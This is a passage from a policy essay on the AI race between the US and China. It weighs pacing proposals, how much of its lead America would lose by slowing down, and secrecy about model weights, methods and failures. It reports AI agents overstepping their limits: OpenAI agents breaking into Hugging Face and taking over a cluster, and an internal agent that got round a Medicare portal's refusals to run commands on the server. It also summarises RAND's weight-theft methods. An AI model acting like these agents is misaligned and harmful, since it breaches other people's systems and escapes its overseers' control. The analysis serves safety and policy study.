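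The independent investigation cannot settle whether haste contributed, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the training decisions and missed warnings of May and June, as well as the agents' takeover of an OpenAI computer cluster on 19 July. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, which may reveal more. For now, insiders' accounts and the decisions to carry on testing support haste as a plausible contributing cause, but nobody has proved it.

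### Companies that stopped anyway

Competition does not always defeat caution, since both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after these incidents. In August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to safety and security work, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Neither company waited for the other to agree, and OpenAI admitted to "significant cost and delays".

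Axios reports that OpenAI also delayed the release of its Astra model while it re-evaluated its safety practices. But it did so after a public disaster, when it had its reputation and legal position to protect, so the delay doesn't show that it would hold back a model without that pressure.

But the pauses were short, and competition continued. In early September, OpenAI researchers celebrated a claimed solution to a famous mathematical problem, which they had attempted after seeing rumours that Anthropic had solved it. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes both companies as racing to sell shares to the public. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation, warned that OpenAI could be "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down alone, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. More than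 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a letter asking for joint pacing of AI development, which Dario Amodei also proposed that September.

A company can therefore stop for a few weeks without losing its place, but the events of 2026 don't show that it could stop for six months.

### Which rivalry is to blame

Almost all the direct evidence concerns rivalry between American companies. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI was racing against Anthropic. Built In recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3 and told employees to drop everything and improve ChatGPT. Anthropic did not mention China when it announced its new policy, and its promise to delay lapses if any competitor, including OpenAI, comes close. Two weeks is short compared with an American lead over China of four to nine months, but a company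 can lose first place among American laboratories in that time.

Chinese competition does add pressure. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was potentially much cheaper to use than the best American models, so it could take customers from every American company. But OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages since May, and its staff had missed the first warnings before K3 came out, so K3's release can't explain those mistakes. The White House has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. If that is true, American companies that release models faster may also help their Chinese competitors improve faster.

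China may affect safety mainly through American politics. Anthropic said it could not keep its promise partly because politicians had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety. AP reports that Trump resists anything that might hinder an industry he considers critical to global competition. Fear of China thus helps prevent rules that might let American companies slow down together, so each company still has to worry about the others.

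Much of the pressure on American companies comes from each other, so Congress could reduce it without China's consent, though a long delay would still raise the question of whether the United States would keep its lead. If the pressure came mainly from China, the companies could not safely slow down without an agreement between the two governments.

### Signs that a company is trading safety for speed

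Outsiders seldom see these decisions being made, but they can see signs of them, such as a safety rule that is weakened just as it starts to apply. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its stricter security standard for the first time and also stopped requiring it to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals a model. Anthropic said the change hardly affected the risk because so few employees could carry out such a theft. That may be right, but readers can check a policy's list of revisions for such changes and ask whether new evidence or an approaching deadline prompted them.

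Launch dates are another clue. If a company announces a date before testing begins, or publishes safety results after release, the tests had little chance of changing the decision to launch. The models tested may also have different protections from the models sold, as OpenAI's did.

Developers can also face a choice between speed and safety in how they train their models. *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* (Lovely, 2026) discusses a report by The Information that OpenAI trained its Astra model in a way that made it more capable but harder to understand. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety to date. If the report is accurate and Astra's written reasoning became harder to follow, OpenAI would have weakened the kind of monitoring it promised to expand after the break-in.

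Departures and reorganisations are harder to interpret. In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD summary *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading the work could weaken it or bring it closer to the people who build the models. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company also fired safety staff involved in the Hugging Face investigation, and that three former employees published a letter disputing allegations about the reasons for the firings. People leave companies for many reasons, and one of the researchers who resigned from OpenAI in February was mainly worried about advertising.

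Outsiders learn more from a departure when the person describes how decisions were made. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, wrote that the company fixes problems only after they appear. He said the pace made this nearly impossible to change from within, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

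The best sign of a company's commitment to safety is how it responds when heeding a warning would slow it down. At OpenAI, staff who receive a severe alert are now supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Outsiders should ask how often staff have paused, and who can overrule them.

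## Slowing down: how much of the lead would be lost

A two-week pause at OpenAI hardly affects the American lead over China, but a slowdown of many months might use it up. Some people think the lead should be used to slow down. Aschenbrenner, for example, wanted to use part of it for safety work during an intelligence explosion. He thought a lead of a year or two would allow this, but a lead of a month or two would leave no room for caution.

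*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the underlying reason, which is that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure that the next generation of systems will be safe. AI may eventually do most of this safety research, but how much time it has will still matter.

Dario Amodei wants to start using the lead now to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or attack computers, and researchers could learn little about those dangers from them. Today's models can do both, so researchers can learn more by studying them. He also thinks that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in worried him too. He fears that within 6 to 12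 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
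2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". They would need government help with this, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

Amodei does not want to halt training. In a passage that Qian quotes, he also argues that democracies should not slow down by more than their lead, because Chinese projects that have not slowed would then pull ahead. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, but the measured lead is only about four to nine months. Under his own rule, democracies could slow down that much only if their lead grew or China slowed down as well.

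### The replies

Sam Altman said he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had called in August for faster American innovation, did not join them.

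President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* responds by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and might well gain from rules that weaker rivals could not afford to follow. That is a good reason to read its proposals closely, but it doesn't affect how much a slowdown would shrink the lead.

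House Speaker Mike Johnson said there could be no moratorium on AI development without losing the competitive edge to China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Amodei had not asked for a moratorium. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But Johnson's objection would also count against a slowdown if each month of American delay shortened the lead by a month. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, seems to have assumed this when he said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The assumption is wrong if China advances more slowly when America does.

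### How much China gains by following

In December 2026 ChinaTalk published an analysis of how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. It estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American laboratories.

The estimate of the present gap comes mainly from Epoch AI, which found an average lag of about seven months between release dates. ChinaTalk would add two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush to release theirs.

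The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, used computing power to estimate what the lead would be if Chinese companies did not follow American ones. It calculated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, this should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

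The result matches the measured gap, but there is little evidence about distillation. Some of it comes from DeepSeek, which used its R1 model's answers to train smaller models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows that the benefit depends greatly on the test. The smallest of these models scored 84 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, compared with 97 per cent for R1, but on a harder set it scored 29 per cent, compared with R1's 80 per cent.

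ChinaTalk calls the whole advantage of following "drafting", after the cyclists who ride close behind a leader to avoid the wind. Distillation is only one part of it. A follower can also copy methods that American laboratories have already proved, without paying for the experiments that failed. American laboratories pay a premium for the newest training data and for tasks on which models learn by trial and error, but suppliers often sell the same material more widely and cheaply a few months later, so a follower can wait for the lower price. Followers also learn from researchers' publications and gossip, and spies may steal secrets or weights. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that drafting is worth slightly more than 6.5 months.

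Experts disagree about the value of distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, thinks it gives a model an excellent start in reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that DeepSeek, one of the three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation in February 2026, had used Anthropic's models rather little. Epoch AI takes the middle position that distillation probably lets a laboratory manage with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

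How much of its lead America would lose by slowing down depends largely on which side of this disagreement is right. If drafting saves China six months or more, an American slowdown would slow China too. If Beren is right, America would lose most of a month of its lead for every month it delayed.

### Limits on computing power and delayed releases

The US government could slow American AI development directly by limiting the compute that laboratories use, or how far they let AI do their research. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would then lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Chinese laboratories learn from American models, which would be less advanced, and they are short of chips themselves. Each step up in capability also takes several times as much compute as the last, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its compute falls back less than one might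 expect.

Alternatively, a government could let laboratories keep building but make them test each model for longer before releasing it. Capability inside the laboratories would grow as fast as before, so this is not strictly pacing. Suppose that the best American models are nine months ahead of China's inside the laboratories and seven months ahead in public, and that the laboratories delay every release by another six months. If Chinese progress depended entirely on released American models, it would be delayed by six months too, so the public lead would stay at seven months and the internal lead would grow to 15. If Chinese progress did not depend on American models at all, the internal lead would stay at nine months and the public lead would shrink to one. Chinese progress probably depends partly on released American models, which is why ChinaTalk expects delays to preserve the internal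 lead and perhaps widen it.

Politicians would need to understand this before ordering such delays, because newspapers might soon report that China had almost caught up. Some customers would also switch to Chinese models, though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would gain all the revenue American ones lost.

Delaying releases gives outsiders more time to prepare for a dangerous model, but it does much less to prevent loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, so a rule about release dates would not have stopped them. A company could also spend the delay using its unreleased model to build the next one. Limits on compute or automated research address those dangers better, but they also shrink the lead more.

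### An illustration: giving up computing power

How much a limit on compute would shrink the lead depends on how many months of progress a given amount of compute produces. The figures here illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast.

If the compute used to train the best models grows fivefold a year, a laboratory that gives up half its compute has as much as it would otherwise have had about 5 months earlier (12 × log(2)/log(5)). A laboratory that gives up a fifth falls back by about 1.7 months (12 × log(1/0.8)/log(5)).

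Other sources imply different exchange rates. IFP's estimate equates 16 times the compute with 13 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates ten times the compute with one to two years. Applied to the same cuts, these rates give the following losses:

| Exchange rate | Give up a fifth | Give up half | Give up three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows fivefold a year | 1.7 months | 5.2 months | 10.3 months |
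| IFP: 16 times the compute is worth 13 months | 1.0 months | 3.3 months | 6.5 months |
| Astral Codex Ten: 10 times is worth 1 to 2 years | 1.2 to 2.3 months | 3.6 to 7.2 months | 7.2 to 14.4 months |

A cut of a fifth uses up little of the lead at any of these rates. A cut of half uses up much of a seven-month lead, and a cut of three-quarters could use up all of it.

These are one-off losses. A laboratory that halves its compute and then lets it grow fivefold a year again stays about five months behind its old schedule. A rule that slowed the growth itself would put the laboratory further behind each year. If compute grew threefold a year instead of fivefold, the laboratory would be 3.8 months behind after one year and 7.6 months after two.

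The arithmetic covers only compute. AI also improves through better methods, which laboratories find by running experiments. These experiments take up most of their compute, according to Epoch AI, so a limit on total compute would slow the search for better methods and reduce the lead by more than the table shows. A limit only on the largest training runs would leave most of this research unaffected. Companies could also soften a limit's effect on research by shifting compute from customers to researchers. The table also leaves out what China learns from American models. If those models were less advanced, China would progress more slowly too, so the lead would shrink by less than the delay to American laboratories.

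### What could make a slowdown cost more

The estimates assume that Chinese laboratories mostly follow American ones. But Chinese laboratories may also make their own discoveries, and a shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to find methods that save compute, as DeepSeek has done. Epoch AI doubts that they will out-invent laboratories with ten times their compute, because testing ideas takes compute and the biggest recent advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI does not rule out a Chinese breakthrough, however. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about later years, when China may make many more advanced chips of its own. A six-month slowdown therefore puts the lead at much less risk than a five-year one.

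Overtaking is also harder than catching up. If every American laboratory stopped today, Chinese laboratories might match them in six or seven months with the help of existing American models. To go further, they would have to rely on their own resources. By ChinaTalk's figures, they would need 13 or 14 months to reach even today's American level with those resources alone. The copied models might speed up their progress by helping with research. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks for a similar reason that the American lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if China then had to advance the frontier by itself.

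Stealing a model's weights could already erase the gap in models, and a slowdown would make the theft more valuable because the stolen model would stay close to the frontier for longer. Delaying releases also leaves a company's best model on its servers for months while nobody outside has anything similar. A laboratory that slows down should therefore spend some of the time on security, which also helps against other thieves.

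Automated research could make each month much more valuable to the leader. If AI systems sped up research tenfold, as in the example from Hendrycks and his co-authors, a leader that stopped for a month would give up ten months of progress at the old pace. If China reached this stage while America held back, it could overtake within weeks. But automated research takes a great deal of compute, and Epoch AI expects it to favour the companies that can run the most copies of the best models, which at present are American. Aschenbrenner wanted to spend these months of automated research on safety. Amodei's November essay proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but nobody has a good way to measure that speed. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure even the frontier itself.

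Finally, a slowdown may be hard to end. Amodei wants companies to take "adequate time" to make their models safe, but researchers can always find another test to run. People blame officials for a disaster they allowed, but few blame them for a medicine that arrives two years late. Companies that have agreed to limit their progress may also come to like having less competition. A slowdown could also never start. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Qi, predicts that no company will really slow down, because each wants the others to do so while it keeps going.

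### When to speed up again

The clearest sign of a shrinking lead would be Chinese models taking less time to match American ones, over several releases, on tests that developers have not seen. A single good model would be weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if a Chinese laboratory did something important that no American laboratory had done, because it could not have copied that from them.

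American companies' efforts to block distillation could show how much Chinese developers depend on it. Anthropic says that its new protections have cut the data that distillers collect from its models by 90 to 99 per cent, according to ChinaTalk. If that is true, and Chinese models are still only six or seven months behind a year from now, distillation probably helped them less than ChinaTalk thinks, and a slowdown would lose more of the American lead than it expects.

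The balance of compute can give an earlier warning, because a country needs chips before it can train a model. If the American advantage fell from 16 times to 8, the lead from compute alone would shrink from 13 months to just under 10, using IFP's conversion of compute into time. Release habits also matter, because delays could mean that a company lacks chips or that it has a better model than the public can test. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the Chinese company Z.ai was delaying releases.

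A government should decide in advance how small the lead may become before it ends the slowdown, allowing for the time it takes to measure the lead and resume development. Suppose testers need two months to recognise that China has caught up somewhat, and an American laboratory needs three months to train a new model. The United States should then speed up when its lead falls to five months. If it started with a seven-month lead, it could lose only two months of it. But if China slowed down half as much as America, the slowdown could last four months. This is enough time for a long series of safety tests, though far less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

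The government should also end the slowdown early if laboratories have finished the safety work it was meant for, or if they are not doing that work. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, ties pacing to a specified level of capability. Such a rule can list the tests a model must pass before work continues, and a law can expire after six months unless Congress renews it.

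A shrinking lead is a weaker reason to resume if the slowdown began because a model had escaped its developers' control. China's progress would not make it safer to keep improving that model. The government would have to compare the danger of coming second with the danger of continuing, and it might decide not to resume.

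## Keeping AI work secret: what to protect and what to disclose

The case for secrecy is much stronger for some kinds of information than for others. A laboratory can hide its model weights, its research methods, how capable its models have become or what has gone wrong. A lead over China is worth little if China can steal it, and a slowdown would give thieves more time, so advocates of secrecy want American laboratories to keep much more of their work secret.

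The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew similar distinctions in 2017, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He expected openness to do mostly good in the short term, but he worried about the period just before very advanced AI arrives. If developers have shared their code and science by then, several may be almost level, and any that gave up time or performance for safety could fall behind. He thought openness about capabilities might have the same effect. Openness about safety techniques and developers' goals worried him much less.

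### Model weights

The case for secrecy is clearest for the weights of a closed model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can never take the copy back.

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner describes the theft he fears most: China steals the weights of an AI that can do AI research, just before an intelligence explosion, and starts its own explosion even if it had been far behind. Both countries would then rush through the most dangerous stage with no time for safety. North Korea or a terrorist group could also use stolen weights, so even someone who doesn't care which superpower wins has a reason to guard them.

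In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defines five levels of security by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside reviews |
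| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from every outside network, eight layers |

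The RAND researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. One method requires only a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a computer. Strong defences against one method do little against another, so a disgruntled cleaner can still steal the weights from a laboratory with excellent software security.

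Level 4 limits how fast data can leave because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days of uninterrupted copying to steal a two-terabyte model.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not reached that level. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report from December, says that security assessments put both companies at level 3 or slightly below. They can probably resist ordinary criminals, but not a determined state. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how much more security the companies would need. Some thought level 3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

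*Security*, a talk by a leader of the SL5 Task Force, describes a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want to make security level 5 an option for American laboratories within three years. In 2024, RAND thought this level was out of reach. Since the talk, a first version of the requirements has appeared as the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

Few losses of model weights are known. RAND counts one, or arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models, from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both apparently came from people the developers had given access. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the Financial Times report, notes that the report contains no evidence of Chinese hackers stealing either American company's models. That lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because most advanced state hackers stay hidden for years.

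Some data centres may also be impossible to secure after construction. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year on *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) and interviewed over 100 specialists for it. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China* reports that they learned of an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. They did not name the company, so outsiders can't check the story. They also described a sabotage method that might cost $20,000 and shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months or more.

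Security measures slow AI development. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that defences against states would also greatly slow safety research. Safety researchers often need to look inside a model, and everyone with access is someone a spy could bribe. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about access, with some insisting that only a few dozen people should be able to reach the weights. Software that lets researchers study a model without copying it would ease part of the conflict between security and safety research.

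### Research methods

Aschenbrenner considered methods even more urgent to protect than weights, because laboratories were already discovering the techniques that AGI would need. He estimated that better methods triple what a laboratory can do with the same compute each year, so stealing two years of methods would help about as much as having ten times as many chips. By the Institute for Progress's conversion from compute to time, ten times the compute equals about 11 months, which is more than the whole American lead. Researchers were discussing methods at parties in San Francisco that were similar in value to the US restrictions on chip exports, which he thought roughly tripled the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories.

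He wanted researchers to work in rooms secured against eavesdropping, with security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave their jobs. He conceded that this would slow American research, but he preferred progress at 90 per cent of full speed to faster progress that China immediately copied. A company that accepted the delay alone might lose customers, so the government would have to require the same security of every company. Laboratories would also suffer less if they started early than if officials imposed military security overnight in a crisis.

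This argument holds if the threat is large enough. A 10 per cent slowdown loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead, the measures are worthwhile when they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by more than about 17 percentage points. Anthropic's six-week delay, about 1.4 months, would have to cut it by 20 points. The actual threshold is higher because a thief with fewer chips would not close the whole gap, but it falls if slowing America also slows China.

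Thieves have targeted methods. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of the company's technology from a staff forum. OpenAI believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign state. A Google engineer named Ding allegedly copied AI source code into a note-taking program on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. According to the indictment, this helped him avoid immediate detection. *Situational Awareness* adds that he was caught only after he had founded start-ups in China.

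Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Tighter security inside the lab would not have stopped this operation, the largest known of its kind, because the companies were distilling a product that anyone could buy.

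Laboratories may struggle to keep their methods secret. Aschenbrenner points to trading firms that protect their strategies even though an employee could give one away in an hour's conversation. He thinks that only dozens of people need the details of any one AI breakthrough. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. They count 44 ways to steal a method. A method may exist in code, in messages and in people's heads, and may take only a few lines to write down. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each employee learns only what the job requires. They adapt the five security levels to methods and find that the lower ones mostly extend what companies already do. The top two could require isolated buildings and limits on travel, remote work and communication.

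Researchers find new methods partly by talking to people on other teams, so strict limits on what teams can share could slow research by more than 10 per cent. Excluding foreigners could slow it by that much too, and policy researchers have warned that it could significantly impede American AI. In 2024, federal and Californian law also prevented OpenAI from rejecting employees because of their nationality.

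The spread of reasoning models gives an idea of how long a secret method lasts. OpenAI released its first one in September 2024 without disclosing its method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a rival model and publicly described how it was trained. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek stole OpenAI's method, and seeing that the idea worked may have been enough for DeepSeek to develop its own version. The secret lasted about four months, which is useful in a close race, but Aschenbrenner expected well-kept secrets to put American laboratories years ahead. American researchers could also learn from DeepSeek's description, and they would lose that benefit if Chinese laboratories became secretive too.

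Disclosing methods that only make AI safer can benefit the United States as well as China. If a Chinese laboratory uses an American technique for detecting deception in its models, Americans are safer too. But many safety techniques also make a model a better product, so disclosing them can also help a competitor.

### How long the atomic secret lasted

Aschenbrenner's best historical example of useful secrecy is graphite. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe later made a faulty measurement that seemed to rule graphite out. With no American result to correct the error, Germany turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed the German bomb. Historians are less sure. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected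 that impurities had spoiled the measurement, but the army still judged pure graphite too expensive, so secrecy at most reinforced a mistake that Germany had made by itself.

Secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this meant a bomb project. Soviet spies had already reported on British plans. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on a detailed description of the plutonium weapon, while Theodore Hall and David Greenglass independently supplied other parts of the design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of that weapon.

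An American congressional committee concluded in 1951 that spying had saved the Soviet atomic bomb program at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway thinks Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. Others put the saving lower, because the main constraint was uranium, which spies could not supply. Perfect security would therefore have extended America's four-year monopoly by perhaps one to three years.

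Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the equivalent of a research method, but the Soviets still had to mine uranium and build reactors. Stolen weights are more like a finished bomb, since the thief needs only enough chips to run them. The atomic precedent therefore suggests that keeping methods secret delays a rival for a limited time, but a theft of weights could do more than that precedent suggests.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy also weakened oversight at home. Soviet intelligence knew about the project before almost anyone in Congress did. A few leaders of Congress learned of the bomb in 1944, and the rest voted money for it without knowing what it was for. Harry Truman, as a senator investigating military waste, agreed not to look into the project's factories. He received his first full briefing in April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

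### How capable the models are

A laboratory that hides its AI models' capabilities may avoid provoking a rival or revealing which line of research succeeded. Formal models of AI races support this up to a point, since public knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk in a race between hostile rivals. But secrecy also prevents hospitals from preparing for attacks they haven't heard of, and Congress from objecting to a system it doesn't know exists. If only a few executives and officials know about the system, they alone decide how to use it.

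Secrecy can alarm a rival as much as openness does. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capability is hard to measure even when the work is public. A government that sees only guarded buildings will probably plan for the worst, as American officials did with Soviet missiles. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues more broadly that treating AI as national defence helps to create the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes. This is a reason to explain publicly what the guards are protecting, though it doesn't make guarding model weights a mistake.

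Openness is also risky because of what Katzke and Futerman discuss as the transparency-security trade-off. The idea comes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why arms control is so rare when arms races are so expensive. An inspector has to see enough to be sure that a state is keeping its promise, but may also learn how to defeat that state's army. If no level of inspection can verify the promise without exposing the army, both states may prefer an arms race.

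The problem is worst for technologies that a country uses widely and whose military and civilian uses look alike, because inspectors have to look at more things and more of them are sensitive. AI in general fits this description, so Katzke and Futerman don't expect arms control for it to succeed. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because nobody depends on it yet and they expect its development to look different from ordinary AI work. A state could keep such training away from the computers that run its military AI, so that inspectors could visit the training site without seeing those computers.

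Their hope depends on a superintelligence project remaining visibly different from ordinary AI product development. But the same companies now train frontier models, sell them to the public and use them to design the next models, so a superintelligence project might look like any large product launch until quite late.

Publishing test results, however, gives away little. A score on a hacking test shows how dangerous a model is without revealing how the laboratory trained it. Evaluators who work inside a company, as Amodei proposes, can go further and publish their conclusions but not the company's methods. Without these evaluators, the public has only the company's word that a secret model is safe.

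According to ProtoThema, the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies significantly threatened some of the encryption that protects bank transfers and diplomatic messages. American authorities added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread, and large technology companies called for a faster move to stronger encryption. The NSA's partial disclosure gave defenders a reason to hurry without giving attackers the mathematics. It may also encourage foreign spies to store more encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, but some were probably doing so already.

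### Failures

An AI laboratory gives away little by admitting that something went wrong. A rival that reads about an American AI agent breaking into a website can check whether its own agents do the same, but the report won't help it train a better model. Secrecy about failures mainly protects a company from embarrassment and lawsuits. The one good reason for a short delay is to give the owner of a flawed system time to fix it before criminals can exploit the flaw.

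When a hacker broke into OpenAI's forum in 2023, executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been stolen and they saw no threat to national security. They may have been right about the threat, but they made that judgement without consulting the agencies that know most about foreign spies.

The delay over an Australian government website in 2026 was harder to defend. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research spending on medicine. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal, which publishes statistics from Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some of the agent's requests and that the agent found a way around the refusals. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents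 that the government gave to parliament:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Government security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
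| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

The damage was small. The agent read aggregate statistics, file names and parts of the portal's internal programs and settings, and it created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. But for 83 days the Australian government did not know that outsiders could run commands on its server.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents* reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, also called the manner of the notification unacceptable. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of training and test runs, which is a fair explanation for the first 54 days. It said it spent the weeks after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts", which is a weak explanation for the next 29 days, since the Australians needed only five days,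 including a weekend, to confirm the flaw after OpenAI's email. The government was also slow, as the news took nine days from OpenAI's email to reach the prime minister's office.

Other organisations have disclosed break-ins faster. Hugging Face announced an attack on its systems on 16 July, three days after it ended. Microsoft discovered on 12 January 2024 that Russian hackers had read its executives' emails, and said so publicly a week later. European law gives companies 72 hours to tell regulators about most breaches of personal data. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Hugging Face and Microsoft were victims who could see the damage on their own systems. Even so, a company whose agent has broken into someone else's computer should warn the owner sooner than a victim would disclose an attack, because the owner may not know about it.

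Governments can also discourage companies from being honest. Australia's review will consider whether OpenAI broke the law, even though OpenAI found the break-in by searching its own records. Companies that expect to be punished for whatever they find will search less carefully. Penalizing them for reporting late would give them a better incentive than penalizing them for what they find.

### Deciding what to do with a finding

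Suppose an American laboratory has trained a new model and has to decide what to do with five pieces of information, two of them research methods.

The weights should stay inside the laboratory. Even the government doesn't need a copy, because its testers can use the model through a controlled connection. RAND warns that a second, less secure copy gives thieves another way to steal the weights.

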